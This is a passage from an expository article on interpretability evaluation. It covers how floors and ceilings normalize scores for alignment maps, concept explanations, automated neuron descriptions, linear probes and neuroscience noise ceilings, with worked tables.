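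The experiments show that researchers can also learn such maps from data. In one task, a small network must decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80% even in a network with random weights. For a third algorithm, which copies the first input, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for it.

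They then used Pythia language models on the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, but the flexible map could still align them with the algorithm. Untrained models of every size reached 100% IIA. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA from the beginning.

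If we use the untrained network as the floor, the most flexible map puts both floor and ceiling at about 100%, so there is no headroom and the normalized score is undefined. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which leaves room to tell a trained network from an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues consider this intuitive evidence for linear features but cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may learn part of the task themselves.

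Restricting the map to linear functions can miss concepts that networks encode non-linearly, and there is good evidence that such concepts exist. A test on new inputs may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's IIA was low. MIB's private test set for this task also contains new names. But even a map that works on new names may have learned a general rule that the network does not use, so the comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

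### When the surrogate does the work

Concept-based explanations of image classifiers have a similar problem. They describe an image by how strongly the model's hidden vector matches the directions for concepts such as wheels, and they give each concept an importance. To measure how faithful an explanation is, researchers need a surrogate, a calculation that turns the concepts back into the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that complex surrogates inflate the faithfulness scores, because a reader would have to do the same complex calculation to get the output from the explanation.

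Their own surrogate, SURF, is a weighted sum. For class *i*, with importances $\alpha_{i,k}$ and concept strengths $p_{i,k}$, it predicts

$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

They compared it with two earlier surrogates, using an explanation known to be perfect. A classifier's last layer is a weighted sum, so its weights, written as directions and importances, explain that layer exactly. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each surrogate picked the same class as the model.

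| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network, one million parameters | 9.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 |
| Reconstruction of the hidden vector | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Weighted sum (SURF) | 100 | 97.5 | 1.3 |

The learned surrogate scores random concepts far above the perfect explanation, so its scores cannot be evidence of faithfulness. A second version, trained to match the raw outputs, scored about 6% in all three cases. The reconstruction does not use the importances, so it cannot detect that they are wrong.

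SURF has an advantage in this test because the perfect explanation has the same form as its surrogate. The test also works only on the last layer, where such an explanation exists, but there it provides both reference points. Kumar and Ahuja measure the error in the predicted probabilities, which is 0 for the perfect explanation and 0.883 for the fully random one. The last column below is a new calculation that rescales their results for seven methods, with the perfect explanation as the ceiling and the random one as the floor.

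| Method | Same class as the model (%) | Probability error | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2 | 0.195 | 0.78 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7 | 0.384 | 0.57 |
| MCD | 99.4 | 0.426 | 0.52 |
| ICE | 98.9 | 0.628 | 0.29 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 0.878 | 0.01 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3 | 0.882 | 0.00 |
| CDISCO | 0.2 | 0.932 | −0.06 |

CRAFT predicts the model's class for nine images in ten, but its probabilities are no better than those of a random explanation. Four methods predict the model's class at almost the same rate, but their normalized scores range from 0.29 to 0.78.

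Even so, an error of 0 may be too strict a standard for these methods. The last layer's weights describe the model perfectly, but their directions may mean nothing to a person. The methods in the table look for concepts that people can recognize, and the lowest possible error under that restriction is unknown. A ceiling has to come from the same class of explanations as the score, with the same surrogate or alignment map. If the reference has more freedom, part of the shortfall is due to the restriction rather than to how well the method did within it.

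### Scoring a description in words

Explanations in words have no such formula for turning them back into an output, so a language model usually does this instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scoring method that Li and colleagues later used for their descriptions. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron in GPT-2 XL, then describes the neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

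A more direct version tests what the neuron does in the network. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, it replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change:

$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{\text{average change with simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron's mean activation}}$$

This score is already normalized, with a constant that carries no information about the text as the floor and a perfect simulation as the ceiling. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead because this test takes a lot of compute.

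They also collected several reference explanations. Contractors and researchers wrote descriptions by hand. A lookup table stored the neuron's average activation for each word, to show how well one can predict the activation without context. GPT-4 also wrote descriptions based on the top words in this table. The team also created "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known explanation.

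Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reports that its researchers found descriptions scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%.

### Why a description can score low

A low score can mean that the description is bad, the simulator is weak, or the neuron has no short description. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed.

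Part of the problem was that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did, and scores rose when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its answer. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, changed only how they presented the activations to the explainer. The original prompt listed every word with its activation, while theirs showed normal text followed by a list of the most activating words. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 on the same neurons and simulator. With GPT-4, the prompt made no significant difference.

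The simulator can also be at fault. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improve with size but had not reached human performance. Lee and colleagues tested neurons that had scored above 0.35 with GPT-4 as the simulator. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, GPT-4's descriptions of these neurons averaged 0.23, although five of the researchers, who didn't know which prompt had produced which description, rated the same descriptions 4.4 out of 5. Part of the drop may come from selection, because neurons chosen for a high score include some that scored high by chance. The human ratings may also be too generous, because the raters compared the descriptions with activations they were shown and did not have to predict new ones.

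The clearest way to measure a simulator's limit is to give it a correct description. Suppose the simulator scores 0.60 with a neuron's correct description and 0 with an unrelated one. A candidate description that scores 0.54 then has a normalized score of 0.90 (0.54/0.60), although its raw score looks mediocre. This only works for neurons whose correct description is known.

For the third cause, Bills and colleagues kept the method but replaced single neurons with directions in a layer, searching for ones that the simulator could predict well. The average score in layer 10 was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. The explainer and simulator can therefore do well when a short description exists, so many neurons probably don't have one. However, the search optimized the directions for this same score, so 0.718 is not an upper bound on the score for a description of any given neuron.

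Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single phrase fits them. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into components, describes each one and revises the descriptions using the real activations. Descriptions with several parts form a larger class than single phrases, so they should have a higher ceiling. Comparing the two without accounting for length would repeat the mistake of comparing a linear map with a flexible one while ignoring the difference in flexibility.

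### Functions with known descriptions

Puzzles avoid the third cause, since each has a short answer by design. Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to compare prompts, scoring each generated description by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the true description. With GPT-4, the original prompt scored 0.856 and the best new one 0.866, with standard errors of about 0.005. This scale lacks both reference points, the similarity between two unrelated descriptions and the similarity between two correct ones worded differently. On randomly chosen real neurons, descriptions from the original prompt had a similarity of 0.817 to OpenAI's descriptions, most of which had scored poorly, so the usable range may be narrow.

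*FIND* (2023) is a larger benchmark of this kind. It contains functions on numbers and strings, as well as synthetic neural modules that, for example, measure how close a word's meaning is to a given topic. The benchmark makes them harder by combining functions or adding bias, approximation and noise. An interpretability method has to describe each function in words or code, and the evaluation compares the description with the actual implementation. A computer can run a description written in code, so no simulator is needed. But noise lowers the best possible score. If a function returns 3*x* + 2 plus a random error, even the correct description cannot predict its output exactly.

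Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar test of SASC, a method that summarizes the phrases a text-processing unit responds to most. SASC recovered 88% of the known descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could search. They suspect these figures are too high, because the method searched texts from the same dataset that defined the right answers.

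Two reported results count against using human descriptions as a ceiling. For synthetic image neurons with known labels, judges slightly preferred descriptions by MAIA, a system that runs its own experiments, to human-written ones. For features of the language model BERT, SASC's descriptions scored higher than human ones on SASC's own metric. Human descriptions are a useful comparison, but a method can exceed them, as Li and colleagues' trained model exceeded its gold labels.

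### Near misses and noisy labels

A description can score well even if it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The group argues that simulation scores favour broad descriptions. The choice of test passages is one possible reason, as a made-up example shows. The feature is active on 10 of 1,000 words, seven of them after "don't", and the passages contain five other uses of "stop". The last column leaves out those five.

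| Description | Precision | Recall | Correlation | Correlation without other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too broad | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

An overly broad description gets the top score if the test contains no near misses, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* therefore searches for such sentences. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether Bills and colleagues' descriptions are too broad or too narrow by checking whether each neuron is active on all the texts that fit its description and on no others.

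*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also uses correlation, which penalizes both kinds of error, but replaces the simulator with people who judge whether a concept is present in an image. This removes the simulator's errors, but having three people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one description would cost about $600, and a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million. A cheaper design selects 180 images per neuron and costs about $2.20, but Oikarinen (2026) expects an error of 20–25% in the correlation, depending on how the answers are combined. That is tolerable for an average over many neurons but makes a single neuron's score hard to interpret. Raters' mistakes can also keep a correct description from reaching a correlation of 1.

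Some descriptions contain claims that nobody can label as true or false. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread discusses a method that explains a model's activations in free text. Claims about the input can be checked, and some are false, such as a reference to a king whom the text never mentions. But the explanations also include claims about whether the model suspects it is being tested, and these have no ground truth.

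*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* uses measured outcomes as labels instead of written reference explanations. Its system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in real transcripts, edits the prompts and records whether the behaviour changes. A second model then has to predict whether a given edit changes the behaviour. CHIVE also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but the evaluation does not treat it as the truth. The second model's accuracy without an interpretability tool would be a natural floor for such a test, because a capable model can guess the effect of many edits from the transcript alone.

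## Floors and ceilings for probes

Probes, which predict some quantity from a model's activations, need a floor of this kind too, because the input alone can reveal the answer. If a probe can locate a New York park from the activations for its name, the model may have an internal map of the city, or the name may contain the word "Brooklyn". For numerical targets, the usual score is *R*², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

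A floor and a ceiling help to interpret how much information a probe can read from a model's activations, but even a high score does not show that the model uses that information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested language models on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, did not use this information when asked directly. Assistant training corrected their answers. Probes also did well at telling German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, and assistant training made this worse on average.

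### Control tasks and conditional probing

One early worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. The table shows their results in percent for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

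| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorizing words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels keep a representation from helping with the control task, so the probe may not be solely responsible.

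Another baseline is a random encoder. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the trained layer had much higher selectivity, however (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words.

Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide what a representation adds. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a representation that encoded only the exceptions would score worse than the word itself. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on the baseline *B* and another on *B* together with the representation *H*:

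$$\text{conditional gain}=\mathrm{Perf}([B;H])-\mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

With ordinary subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors, and its second layer had 0.16. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits respectively, half the apparent difference between the layers.

Both methods have a floor but no ceiling. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) came closer to a normalized score by reporting the fraction of the error on shuffled targets that a probe removes. This score treats zero error as the ceiling, even if the input doesn't contain enough information to reach it.

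### How much the input reveals

Garg replaces this assumed ceiling with one that depends on the data. Let *T* be the target, *I* the whole input and *O* a declared set of simple inputs that is part of *I*. The floor and ceiling are

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Var(*T* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the target that remains once *O* is known. As before, the normalized score is (*R*² − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where *R*² is the probe's score.

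No probe can beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input, so any prediction from the activations is also a prediction from the input. The average value of *T* given *I* has the lowest mean squared error of all predictions from the input, and its *R*² is the ceiling. This bound holds for every layer of both trained and untrained networks. A probe can score below the floor, because a model can discard the simple inputs and leave the probe with less information than *O* contains.

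The best possible prediction sets the ceiling, however much computation that prediction takes. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version. A linear probe may therefore fall short of the ceiling even if the activations have lost no information.

Headroom can vanish when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable the model has to infer, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. It can also vanish when the input reveals little about that variable, which is called weak identification. As a small example that is not from the paper, let *T* = *O* + *aZ*, where *O* and the hidden variable *Z* are independent and each have variance 1. If the rest of the input reveals a share *q* of the variance of *Z*, the floor is 1/(1 + *a*²) and the ceiling is (1 + *qa*²)/(1 + *a*²).

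| Case | *a* | *q* | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample headroom | 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Weak target sensitivity | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| Weak identification | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

A probe can score 0.99 when target sensitivity is weak, even if the model has inferred nothing about *Z*. When identification is weak, a probe cannot score above 0.51, even on a perfect model.

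### A falling score without a worse representation

Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine 32 simulated studies into one estimate, as a medical meta-analysis does. Each model receives every study's reported effect and sampling variance σ², the uncertainty due to limited data. Its inputs don't include the heterogeneity τ², the variance of the true effects between studies. A good estimate weights each study by 1/(σ² + τ²), so the model has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects.

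The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs are the sampling variances, and the full input adds the reported effects. Because the data are simulated, Garg could calculate both reference points exactly. He then tested the largest model on data in which heterogeneity dominates, as in training, and on data in which sampling variance dominates.

| | Data as in training | Shifted data |
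|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalized score | (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 | (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 |

The representation recovers about the same share of the headroom as before, although its raw score makes it look much worse. The share rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but that is less than the variation of 0.06 to 0.08 between training runs. The headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling fell, so the main cause is weak identification. Conditional probing without a ceiling would also have made the representation look much worse, because the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

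The result concerns the representation, not the model's final answers, whose mean squared error rose twelvefold. That error went from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an ideal estimator that knows the true heterogeneity. Some of the increase in this ratio is unavoidable because the model has to infer the heterogeneity, but Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing it. The model may therefore also make worse use of the information on shifted data.

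As with attributions, a ceiling that is too low makes the score too high. When Garg allowed only linear predictors, the estimated ceiling on the original data fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the normalized score rose from 0.78 to 0.95.

On real data, Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much each gene's activity varies between cells. The raw scores were 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the amount of sequencing per cell, a purely technical measure, predicted 0.60 of the variance in the first dataset and 0.13 in the second. The normalized scores were therefore similar, at 0.57 and 0.52.

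### Four claims about language models

Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies. Here the simple inputs are surface descriptions of the text, such as counts of short letter sequences. The floor is the score of a predictor trained on these inputs with the probe's own training data. The table reports *R*² for places and accuracy for everything else.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Normalized score |
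|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location, US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine or theirs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
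| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. The claim holds for the world and the United States, where the probes do much better than spelling alone. It has no support for New York City. There, the largest model's score, shown in the table, is within the floor's margin of error, and the smallest model scores only 0.22. Borough names and numbers in the place names could explain both results.

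In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc but ignores the flips. A linear probe that labels squares black or white scores below this floor, so its score is not evidence that the model tracks the flips. A linear probe that labels squares "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, recovers 92% of the headroom. The claim that the model represents the board therefore holds most clearly for this relative encoding.

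Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, wording alone predicts the answer with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's success on the same kind of statement is weak evidence for their claim. Probes trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations give better evidence, because wording predicts the answer there no better than guessing. But transfer between datasets doesn't always work. A probe trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations scored 0.75 on one model and 0.37 on a larger one.

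A floor can also fall far below chance. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements was wrong on every "smaller than" statement, because the cues it had learned were reversed. With that floor of 0, the largest model's probe would get a normalized score of 0.55, even though its accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than guessing. Garg does not normalize in such cases.

**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues reported that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A text classifier is about as accurate as their probes on all four. Language models playing users with these attributes generated the conversations, so the text was meant to reveal those attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the model represents its user. Testing that would require conversations without such cues.

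For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg sets it to 1 for the other three studies because he cannot estimate it. Predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge of the world, which no predictor can learn from the probe's training data. If the real ceiling is below 1, a positive normalized score is too low. With a ceiling of 0.95, the score for world places would be (0.91 − 0.61) / (0.95 − 0.61) = 0.88 instead of 0.77. The ceiling cannot be below the probe's own score, so if the floor is right, the true normalized score lies between 0.77 and 1.

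The floor may be wrong too, because a better text classifier could raise it and lower the normalized score. For user attributes, the gap between the floor and the ceiling is too small for a stable normalized score. A second probe for the user's age scored 0.96, only 0.02 below the floor, but its normalized score is −0.78. Garg therefore compares raw scores for these attributes.

### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

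Neuroscientists have long used a different ceiling when they predict brain recordings from the activations of a neural network. The brain never responds to the same image in exactly the same way twice, so no model can predict a recording perfectly. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect model could get despite this variation, and researchers estimate it by repeating the same stimulus. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the highest possible correlation with the average of *n* repetitions as

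$$NC=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the signal, the part of the response that repeats, and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise.

*CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* (2025) uses three repetitions per image and scales the responses of each voxel, a small volume of the brain, to a variance of 1. Suppose one voxel's responses to the same image have a variance of 0.75, which leaves a signal variance of 0.25. Averaging three repetitions reduces the noise variance to 0.25 as well, so the noise ceiling is √(0.25/0.50), or 0.71. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.60 with the average response reaches 0.60/0.71 = 85% of the ceiling.

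The same model explains 0.36/0.50 = 72% of the explainable variance. Both figures are correct, but dividing the correlation of 0.60 by the explainable variance of 0.50 would give an impossible 120%. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often confuse the two scales.

The two ceilings measure different limits. Averaging over twelve repetitions would remove more noise and raise the noise ceiling in the example to 0.89, but it would not raise Garg's ceiling, which depends on how much the input reveals about the target. The noise ceiling also has no floor for simple inputs, so a model could get close to it using only obvious features of the images.

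Estimates of the noise ceiling can be too low. Several common estimators leave out differences in how people respond to a film, even though a model fitted to each person can predict those differences. Another method predicts each person's recording from other people's recordings and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues find that this extrapolation also tends to be too low, which may explain why published scores often exceed ceilings estimated this way. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalized score, capped at 1, which would be 0.60 to 0.85 in the example.

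### Who chooses the floor

The data determine the ceiling, but the floor depends on what the researcher counts as a simple input. Garg shows how much this choice matters by testing three floors for Othello, each with more information than the last. The last two columns give the linear probes' normalized scores.

| What the floor knows | Floor | Black or white | Mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
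| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed a disc on the square, and when | 0.80–0.81 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The black-or-white probe recovers a third of the headroom when measured from the first floor, but none when measured from the third. The result for "mine or theirs" hardly depends on the choice of floor.

The negative score is also ambiguous because the activations might lack some information about who placed each disc but still contain some about the flips. Garg checked this by giving a linear probe both the activations and the simple inputs. This probe was no more accurate than one given only the simple inputs, so the activations add nothing that a linear probe can use to predict whether a disc is black or white.

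*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several floors for a probe that identifies emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Training on shuffled labels gives 10.6%, while a classifier that uses only word frequencies gives 54.6%. With a ceiling of 100%, the normalized score is 0.59 with the first floor and 0.20 with the second, so reporting only the first could make a modest result look impressive. The first floor tests whether the probe found any real pattern, and the second tests whether the activations add information beyond word frequencies.

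Choosing the strongest available floor is a partial safeguard. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes for unsafe prompts with the best of four text-only classifiers. But a floor can also be too strong. If Garg's Othello floor simulated the flips, it would score 1, and no probe could score higher, however well the model represented the board. The floor has to leave out the computation under study, and researchers may disagree about what that computation is.

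Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting several floors of increasing strength. He did this for a model fine-tuned on molecules, starting with a floor that used only each molecule's chemical composition and charge, then adding its shape and other physical properties. For one of the two energies he probed, the normalized score stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 with all four floors, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice among them.
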